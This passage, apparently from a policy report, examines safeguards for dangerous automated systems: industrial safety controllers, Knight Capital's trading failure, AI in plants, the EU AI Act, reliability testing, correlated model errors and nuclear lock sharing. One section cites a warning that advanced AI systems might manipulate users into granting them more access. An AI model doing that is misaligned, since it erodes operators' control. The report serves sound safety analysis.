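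The malware contained bugs, and several safety controllers detected an anomaly and shut the plant down safely. Investigators looking into the shutdown found the malware. The failsafe design worked, but the outcome also depended on the attackers' mistakes. The intruders later got back into a file server to learn how the plant had responded. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute, and the Department of Justice charged a programmer who worked at an institute affiliated with Russia's defence ministry.

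The integrity levels are of little use in judging the risk of an attack like this, because they are based largely on how often parts fail, and engineers can't measure in a laboratory how often an intruder will act. Voting doesn't help much either, because someone who can rewrite one controller's program can probably rewrite the others.

The FBI recommends keeping safety systems on isolated networks. If other computers need data from these systems, a one-way gateway can let readings out without letting commands in. Many safety controllers have a physical key switch that must be in the "program" position before they accept new software. The FBI advises owners to keep track of the keys and to set an alarm that sounds whenever a switch is in that position.

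A supervisory controller on a drone has the same weakness if it accepts updates by radio. Requiring a technician to connect a cable would close that route, but this might be too slow for an army that changes its software every week. The army could allow radio updates for the main controller and require a cable only for the monitor, which should change far less often.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

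Financial firms use software that can do great damage before anyone understands what is happening. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the American markets regulator, traces the firm's erroneous trading orders to an incomplete software update. A technician copied new code to seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a new type of order activated it. The function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. Programmers moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so the server kept sending orders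 for shares that the firm had already traded.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error, but the firm had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw on a monitoring screen that large positions were building up, but the screen did not display the firm's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well. They had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system from the market.

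An automatic limit would have worked much faster. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in positions, counting both shares it owned and shares it owed. At the average rate over the 45 minutes, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

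An American rule already required such a control. Since 2011, brokers have had to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes or duplicates. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

European regulators also require an off switch. *Kill functionality*, an article of the EU's rules on algorithmic trading that Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires a firm to be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, considers this essential when an algorithm is not behaving as expected. The switch cancels only orders that have not yet gone through. At Knight it could have stopped further losses, but the firm would still have owned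 whatever it had already bought.

Exchanges have their own limits in case a firm's controls fail. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes a mechanism, approved two months before the Knight incident, that prevents trades in a share after a sudden large price move. The permitted price range doubles for most shares in the last 25 minutes of the day, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. Trading across the whole American market also halts if the S&P 500 index falls by 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day, which Fidelity says happened four times in March 2020. Price limits would not catch every malfunction, since the SEC linked Knight's trades to price moves of more than 5 per cent in only 75 of the 154 shares involved.

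Knight's software was conventional, but none of these limits depends on how a program makes its decisions. The SEC suggested that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. An air-defence battery could similarly stop after a set number of launches in a minute until a person allowed it to continue. The pause would do more harm in air defence than in a market, because an enemy could send enough missiles to trigger it.

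### Why machine learning stays outside the protective function

Engineers can already use machine learning to run a plant more efficiently or predict when a pump will fail, but they are much more reluctant to let it decide whether to shut the plant down. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above.

According to the IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, traditional safety arguments rely on showing that a system behaves predictably and that all of this behaviour is safe. Developers build AI with very different methods from those in the conventional standards, so they cannot demonstrate its safety by following the usual steps. The IET concludes that they need alternative safety arguments, and says that there are no agreed norms for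 good practice yet.

The errors also differ in kind. Rausand distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a worn valve, from systematic failures, which are caused by the design and persist until someone changes it. Most of a learned model's errors are systematic. If the model misclassifies a certain pattern of vibrations, three copies of it will all make the same mistake, and a two-out-of-three vote between them will not catch it.

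IEC 61508 also limits the safety integrity level (SIL) that engineers can claim for complex parts. The limit depends on the share of a part's failures that are harmless or detected by its own diagnostics. If that share is below 60 per cent and there is no backup, a simple part can still reach SIL 1, but a complex one is not allowed. To calculate the share, engineers need a list of the ways the part can fail, and no such list exists for a neural network.

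The usual solution is to let the model run the plant within limits that a conventional protection system enforces. This is an industrial form of runtime assurance, and it works only if the protection system isn't needed too often. Suppose the system fails 1 in every 1,000 times it is needed. If it is needed once every 10 years, it would let an accident through about once in 10,000 years. A learned controller that increased output by running close to the pressure limit might create that need every month. Even if the protection system stayed just as reliable, an accident would then occur about once every 83 years.

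A learned model might still improve safety by recognising a dangerous combination of readings that no single threshold would catch. Engineers could allow it to request a shutdown but never to prevent one, so that its errors could not block the conventional system. False alarms would be the main problem. A model that checked the plant every minute and wrongly requested a shutdown once in 10,000 checks would shut it down about 53 times a year. Most owners would probably connect the model to an operator alarm instead.

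### Guidance for plants that use AI

In December 2025 nine security agencies from seven countries published joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. One reason is that these models can produce plausible but false information. Many also include deliberate randomness, so the same input can give different outputs.

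The advice is less strict about other uses. Small predictive models already run on some local controllers, where they detect anomalies or help keep equipment in a safe state. CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. Plants should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they switch.

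That fallback works only if the staff can still run the plant without AI, and CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to do so. It recommends training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound and feel of a machine. It also advises owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data to the AI system but the AI has no standing connection back into the plant, to keep intruders out. This suits a model that predicts when a generator will need repairs, but not one that adjusts the generator every second, because an attacker could use the same connection that carries the model's commands. The guidance is voluntary, so its effect depends on regulators, insurers and the plants' owners.

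### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, disregard their output and interrupt them with a stop button or similar control that brings them to a halt in a safe state.

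Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this but does not make either compulsory in every case. Unlike IEC 61508, it does not set a maximum failure rate.

A power grid, like an aircraft in flight, has to keep running, so stopping its AI safely means handing control to conventional software or to people who are ready to take over. A stop button could meet the wording of Article 14 but would be of little use without either replacement.

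These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its stop and fail-safe rules will not apply to autonomous weapons.

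### Limiting permissions by where a system works

A plant owner who cannot verify a model can still restrict what it is able to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that methods for measuring a model's capabilities and tendencies are not mature enough to be the main basis for rules. It proposes looking at three things outside the model. The deployment context is the setting and task, and Apollo classes critical infrastructure and military use as high-stakes. Affordances are the actions the model's tools and connections make possible. Permissions are the limits on how the model may use them.

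For example, the same language model might work in three parts of a gas company:

| Where it works | What it can reach | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Customer accounts | Answer questions and book visits |
| Maintenance planning | A copy of the plant's sensor records | Read the records and propose repairs |
| Control room | Live readings and the control system | Suggest new settings, which an operator has to approve |

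None of the three can reach the protection system. Each has only the access its task requires, a principle security engineers call least privilege. Apollo also recommends examining every action a tool makes possible, including unintended ones. For instance, a program that can write repair orders could schedule work on all the backup pumps for the same day. The company might prevent this with a fixed rule that at least one pump must always stay in service.

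These limits hold even if the model is more capable or less reliable than its developer believes, but only if separate equipment enforces them. For example, a network with no route from the model to a valve is a stronger safeguard than an instruction telling the model not to open the valve.

Permissions also tend to grow. An operator who has approved 500 sensible suggestions in a row may ask why the model can't apply the next one itself, and a competitor may already allow this. Apollo expects economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems more access over time, and warns that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it. A company could treat each new permission as a change to the plant's safety design, requiring a new hazard analysis and approval from someone who doesn't benefit from the extra output. This would slow the growth in access, but the reviewers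 would still have to judge how reliable the model was.

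## How far reliability can be shown

Anyone deciding whether to give an AI system more access, or to let a weapon fire without supervision, needs to know how often its safeguards fail. The most direct evidence is a long run of successful tests. The run must lengthen in proportion to the reliability engineers want to show, and for the most dangerous systems it soon becomes too long to carry out.

### The rule of three

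If a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. One failure in *n* trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

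| Failure rate to show | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

A few tests show very little about reliability. NASA tried its autonomous rocket-termination system on eight shadow flights before relying on it. Even if all eight succeeded, they could not alone rule out a failure rate of 31 per cent (calculated exactly, because the rule is only approximate for so few trials). NASA must have relied mainly on other evidence, such as simulations and code checks.

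The rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose a drone passes 3 million trials in clear weather, but 1 in 100 real missions takes place in fog, where the drone makes a dangerous mistake 1 time in 10. Its true failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher than the trials indicated. Simulators can easily produce fog, but only the kinds their programmers thought of.

### Where testing runs out

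Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

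Programs improve as engineers fix bugs. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend using data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

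Reliability is easier to show for a program that makes few decisions. Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, so the failure rate per input must be extremely low. If a program made only one decision a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli set such programs aside because they are rarely real-time systems, but some weapon safeguards are similar. A computer can test a code lock or a boundary check millions of times and check each result automatically. It cannot do this for a check on whether a vehicle is an ambulance, because a person has to establish the right answer for every image.

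Testing can therefore support moderate claims, such as one failure in 1,000 demands. The software engineer Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, recommends statistical testing but recognises that it is hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

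### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers usually work around this limit by combining safeguards. If two monitors each miss one dangerous case in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same case once in a million. Showing that each monitor meets the one-in-1,000 rate takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, so the approach looks practical.

Common-cause failures remove most of the benefit of a second monitor. Suppose two monitors each fail in one case in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail together in one case in a million. But if a tenth of each monitor's failures come from something that disables both, such as fog or a shared power supply, they fail together in about 0.1 × 0.001 of cases, or one in 10,000, which is about a hundred times as often. A third monitor would not help if the same cause disabled it too.

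| Share of failures with a common cause | Two monitors both miss | Three monitors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 1% | about 1 in 90,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |

Engineers cannot measure this share by testing each monitor alone. They have to observe joint failures, and ruling those out takes as many trials as testing the combined system directly. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century-long test would probably still show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

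### Separate authors, same mistakes

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumption on a weapon-like task. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They used the same specification but worked separately. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

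Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 tests with more than one failure.

Students at both universities made some of the same mistakes, so having the same teachers cannot alone explain the shared faults. Some of the geometry was hard, and students went wrong in the same places. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied one problem and fairly short programs, and that using several versions might still improve reliability, though by less than the theory predicted.

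In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write code. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the entry test. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, despite being written in different languages and by models from different companies.

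Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting removed errors made by only one of the three programs, but some trios still failed 419 times because at least two of their programs shared the same fault.

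Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30 per cent.

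Language models also make similar mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If a buyer picks the two best models, their errors may therefore be less independent than expected.

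Extra copies of a model add little when their errors are strongly correlated. By a standard formula, *n* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation ρ are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand to less than 1.5. Using different suppliers may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, although some answers had probably leaked into the training data.

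*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such results depend on the baseline. Two models may both fail on a question because it is hard, without influencing each other. This distinction matters little for a safeguard, because two monitors that both fail in fog leave a weapon unprotected whatever the reason. These studies did not test target recognition, so their figures do not apply to it directly. But the studies give designers a reason to pair a learned model with a different kind of instrument, such as a radar altimeter or a clock, rather than another learned model.

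### Why war is harder than industry

Sabotage aside, dangerous conditions in a chemical plant arise more or less at random, so a random sample of conditions is a fair test, but an enemy chooses the conditions a weapon faces. Suppose a target classifier fails on one paint pattern in 100 million. Three million random tests would probably miss it. An enemy who finds the pattern can paint it on every vehicle, and the classifier's failure rate against that enemy then approaches 100 per cent.

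ARI cites experiments in which a few pieces of tape made image-recognition software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An enemy might also tamper with the training data so that the model learns to mistake one class of vehicle for another. Testers who drew their test images from the same corrupted data would not notice the error.

Conditions also change faster than testers can work. Strictly, the trial count for the rule of three restarts at zero with every software update, because the new version may contain new faults. If an army updates its drones weekly and runs 3,000 trials a week, testing alone can show at best that each version fails less than about once in 1,000 trials, however many years the testing continues. The army can reuse evidence about unchanged parts, but retraining a model may change its behaviour in every situation.

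Opposing automated systems can also interact in ways that neither side has tested. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set their prices automatically, one at 0.9983 times its rival's price and the other at 1.27 times. Each rule was harmless alone, but together they raised the prices by about 27 per cent each round, until a textbook on flies cost more than $23 million. UNIDIR lists a "flash war" between autonomous weapons among the possible causes of failure. To test for one, each side would need the other's software, which is normally secret.

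### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will have serious accidents, which he called normal accidents, however well people run them. These systems are both complex, so that parts affect each other in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can understand it. Extra safeguards may increase the risk by adding parts that can interact. UNIDIR expects autonomous weapons to be both complex and tightly coupled. It cites Chernobyl, the two lost space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig as disasters that happened despite careful design, training and backups.

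Researchers at Berkeley reached a more hopeful view in the 1980s by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power plants, which ran dangerous equipment with few accidents. They credited constant practice, overlapping checks, leaders who put safety first, and junior staff who could stop an operation. Commercial aviation's safety record supports their view. According to the National Academies, at the 2022 level of risk, someone who took a jet flight every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. The US Navy also tightened its submarine standards after the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, and it has not lost a submarine certified under the new standards.

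The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in 1993 using records of American nuclear forces, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. He found many close calls and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. In January 1968, for example, a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near an early-warning radar base at Thule in Greenland. One of the aircraft's tasks was to guard against false warnings by confirming that the base was still there if communications failed. If a bomb had produced a nuclear explosion, the crash could itself have caused a false warning, because commanders could have mistaken the explosion for the start of a Soviet attack.

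Neither theory is easy to refute. Perrow's gives no accident rate, so a long safe record does not contradict it, while the Berkeley researchers chose organisations that were already doing well. The practices they described also depend on frequent feedback. A carrier crew lands aircraft every day and learns from small mistakes, but an air-defence crew may never fire at a real missile until a war starts, as the Patriot incidents of 2003 showed. High-reliability methods probably help most with routine tasks such as loading and guarding weapons, and least in the first days of a war.

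### When a safeguard causes the accident

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this by moving the tail's horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

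On 29 October 2018 that sensor gave a false reading on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. On 10 March 2019 a false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation, but it had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It had also changed the system during development so that each activation could move the stabiliser about four times as far as in the original design.

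Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree too much. MCAS also now acts only once per event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls. A supervisory controller on a drone needs similar limits because a false alarm triggers its fallback, which could kill people if it is a dive or a self-destruct charge.

A safeguard that works perfectly can still lead people to take more risks. In the 1980s, researchers in Munich compared taxis with and without anti-lock brakes, which stop wheels from locking during hard braking. Over several years, both groups had about the same number of accidents. Observers who rode along found that drivers with the new brakes turned more sharply and left less distance to the car in front. Extra risk-taking does not always cancel the whole benefit of a safeguard. Seat belts, for example, have saved many lives.

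Commanders could respond as the taxi drivers did. If a monitor prevents nine out of ten wrong attacks, and this persuades an army to fly ten times as many autonomous missions, the number of wrong attacks stays the same. The locks on American nuclear weapons similarly made generals willing to move bombs closer to the front. Test reports should therefore give the expected number of accidents at the planned level of use as well as the failure rate per mission.

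### What a proof covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers, which can include rare cases that testers would never try. For the armed vehicle that brakes before a boundary, engineers could prove that the monitor always switches in time if the brakes deliver at least 10 m/s², the sensors stay within their stated error and the vehicle starts inside its safe set.

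In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler stress that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system for them from the start. DARPA's researchers showed that this can work on a real aircraft by rebuilding the software of an uncrewed Boeing helicopter around a small operating-system core that others had already proved correct. Hired attackers were given full access to one part of the onboard computer but could not break into the flight controls.

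The proof does not show that the specification is right. If the road is gravel and the brakes deliver only 5 m/s², the vehicle crosses the boundary even though its software does exactly what engineers proved it would do. In both 737 MAX crashes, MCAS largely worked as Boeing had specified. Proofs also rest on assumptions about the computer chip and the tools that translate source code into instructions for it.

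Researchers can prove some properties of small neural networks. In 2017 a Stanford team checked networks for an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and the team could state requirements such as "if the intruder is far away, do not order a sharp turn". An image classifier is much harder to verify, mainly because nobody can write a mathematical definition of every image that shows an ambulance. Other researchers later showed that rounding errors in computer arithmetic can invalidate proofs like the Stanford team's.

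### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Since no single method is enough, many industries require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the armed vehicle, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
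| The monitor switches in time | Mathematical proof | The vehicle or its sensors differ from the model |
| The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² | Tests on gravel, mud and ice | Worn brakes or an untested surface |
| The position error stays below 30 metres | Trials under jamming | A new way of falsifying satellite signals |
| The fallback fails less than once in 1,000 demands | 3,000 trials without a failure | A software update |
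| Crews leave the monitor switched on | Logs from exercises | Frequent false alarms in combat |

Operating experience can show whether these claims still hold after the vehicle enters service. If engineers find from its logs that the vehicle often slides further than the model predicts, they can correct the braking figure before an accident. The National Academies warn that a safety case depends on operating conditions being similar to those its designers considered. They also note that people tolerate different levels of risk in civilian and military use, even for the same aircraft, so engineers cannot choose the main claim alone.

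A safety case can become a formality. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed the danger and left about 40 per cent of the identified hazards open. Its writers had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. That record did not justify the assumption, because the air force had added air-to-air refuelling years after the Nimrod entered service. Independent reviewers have a better chance of catching such errors, provided they have enough time and staff.

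### The capacity to test military AI

In the United States, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does much of that independent review. The military services carry out most of the tests. The director's office approves the test plans for major weapons and reports to Congress on whether the tests were realistic and the weapons worked.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said the cuts would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The services kept their own test organisations, so the order did not end testing, but it left fewer people outside the services to question the results. The two-thirds budget cut proposed for fiscal 2027 would reduce the office's capacity further.

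In April 2026 ARI called on Congress to require AI suppliers to show that their systems are robust and can be overseen before they receive a contract. Each system would come with a standard document listing its tests, training data, known failure modes and suitable uses. This would give a small test office a better starting point, although suppliers would have an incentive to describe their failures narrowly. ARI also doubts whether current checks on the origin of training data are good enough for critical military uses.

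Cost will determine how much testing each weapon gets. If a drone costs $1,000 and every trial destroys one, 3,000 trials cost $3 million, which a large programme could afford for a major new version but probably not every week. With a $1 million missile, they would cost $3 billion. Testers can reuse a vehicle or fire at simulated targets, but specialists still have to design realistic enemy tactics and examine the failures, and the Pentagon has cut the number of these specialists.

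## How nuclear safeguards were shared with rivals, and when they were not

A country that tests its own safeguards thoroughly is still in danger from a rival that does not. If a Soviet officer had launched a missile without orders in 1962, the locks on American weapons would not have stopped him, and Washington might have responded as if Moscow had ordered the attack. Helping a rival build better locks therefore seems to benefit both sides, but the United States has sometimes given such help and sometimes refused. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tried to explain why in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), using archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases.

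| Recipient | Safeguards at issue | Earlier contact between weapons engineers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | The concept of the permissive action link | Almost none | Shared |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex warhead safety and security devices | Some visits, then a narrow programme | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Basic security equipment and complex devices | Little | Basic equipment shared, complex devices withheld |
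| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex warhead security work | Frequent from 1992 | Shared |

### From an idea to a working device

Ding starts with the safeguard itself, whereas most earlier explanations concentrated on what the supplying state wanted. The idea behind the permissive action link, a coded lock on the arming circuit, can be stated in a few words. A competent engineer can start designing a lock from that description, which reveals nothing about any particular bomb.

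More complex safeguards are harder to share. For example, designers of the environmental sensing device that detects a missile's flight rely partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn on the job and cannot fully write down. They also have to fit the device to a particular weapon, which means discussing how that weapon works, and either side may reveal secrets in the process. Ding argues that engineers can do this only if they trust each other and know where the limits are, and that they build this trust through earlier technical exchanges. Without it, a transfer may fail even when both governments want it.

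Even a storage container can raise questions about a weapon's design. In 1992 American engineers began work on an accident-resistant container for the plutonium cores of dismantled Russian warheads. To design it, they needed to know roughly how large the cores were and how much heat they gave off. Jerry Freedman, who worked on the project at Sandia, one of the American weapons laboratories, says in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023) that both were delicate subjects.

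### The Soviet Union, 1961–1963

The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to know about its new locks for nuclear weapons. In December 1962, six months after Kennedy ordered them for the weapons in Europe, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech in Michigan. The idea also reached the Soviet Union through the press and meetings between scientists. The speech came only weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, so even extreme hostility did not prevent this kind of help.

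Soviet engineers later built their own coded locks. It is unclear how much the American hints influenced them, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to stop officers from firing without orders and might have had the locks built anyway.

### China, 1990–1999

China first asked for help well before 1990, when Ding's case begins. In 1982 Harold Agnew, who had told the sentry at the German airfield to shoot the bomb, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen, having retired as director of Los Alamos. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that the Chinese asked for help with permissive action links and that Agnew took their request to Washington. Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

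Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, tried to build regular cooperation with China's weapons laboratories. In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, he and his colleagues concluded that China had built its warheads mainly for reliability and depended on handling rules to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that prevents a significant nuclear yield if the conventional explosive accidentally goes off at any single point.

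That October, Hecker took four colleagues to the main Chinese weapons laboratory in Mianyang. Their hosts spoke candidly and were particularly interested in working together on the built-in safety and security of warheads. But their openness had limits, and Hecker did not know at the time that the laboratory was conducting a nuclear test that week.

Hecker recommended warhead safety as one of four areas for cooperation, but the State Department restricted the programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Officials from six agencies supervised it. Hecker writes that most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

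In June 1998, working within these limits, the two sides demonstrated equipment in Beijing for guarding and tracking nuclear material. The following year a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the cooperation stopped. An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage, but thought that contacts between the laboratories might be valuable for safety and for command and control.

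When American officials tried to restart the exchange a few years later, the Chinese general in charge wanted a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration would write "legal" but not "beneficial". The wording mattered to Chinese weapons scientists because many people in China, including some of their own relatives, now believed the scientists had copied their bombs.

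Hecker's account partly supports Ding's argument. American and Chinese weapons engineers never had the long period of joint work that Ding considers necessary for sharing complex safeguards, but one reason was that the US government would not allow it. If the Chinese were ready to discuss warhead safety in 1994, the lack of technical contact may have resulted from this political refusal rather than caused it. However, Hecker wanted the programme to succeed and may overestimate how much the Chinese would have revealed.

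### Pakistan, 1998–2003

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might seize a Pakistani weapon or the material for one, so they gave Pakistan a secret aid package worth about $100 million. According to a 2007 report in The New York Times, it included training, helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment. The United States did not supply its more complex warhead safeguards.

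Pakistani officials had their own reasons to be wary. Foreign engineers who helped secure the arsenal might learn where the weapons were and how they worked, and an American lock might contain a hidden kill switch that would let Washington disable the weapons in a crisis. Some European politicians had a similar worry about the F-35 in 2025, but Pakistan would have been risking its ultimate defence.

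This fear is difficult to remove. To rule out a hidden switch, Pakistan would have had to examine every part of the lock. The United States would have been reluctant to allow that if similar parts guarded its own weapons. To fit the lock properly, American engineers would have needed details of the Pakistani warhead, which Pakistan wanted to keep secret.

A state that receives only the concept avoids this problem because its own engineers build the lock. Pakistan has since said that it developed its own coded locks, though outsiders cannot check how well they work.

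### Russia, 1994–2007

Russian and American engineers had much more practice working together by the time their governments reached an agreement. A Soviet delegation came to Washington in November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union broke up, to ask for containers and emergency equipment. In December 1992 Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos raised the subject of dismantling warheads, but the US government did not respond for months.

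Sandia went ahead without waiting for a formal agreement. It set up a $1 million account, got State Department permission for joint seminars, and spent most of the money in Russia. In July 1993 six Americans met about 30 Russian specialists in Yekaterinburg, where they agreed to hold workshops on risk assessment and safe transport. They also thought a shared glossary would be useful. By the end of September they had 40 small projects under way, worth $500,000 in total.

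Four symposia on warhead safety and security followed between October 1993 and March 1994, two in each country, according to CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*. Both governments treated these meetings as a temporary measure while they negotiated the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which they signed on 16 December 1994.

The participants' recollections match Ding's account of how trust develops. Rady Ilkaev, a senior Russian weapons scientist, told the Center for Nonproliferation Studies that suspicion gave way "step by step" to a professional interest in shared problems. The Americans were ahead in technical safety, and the Russians wanted to learn from them without discussing sensitive research. Lev Ryabev, a senior official in Russia's atomic energy ministry, said there would have been suspicion if only one side had benefited.

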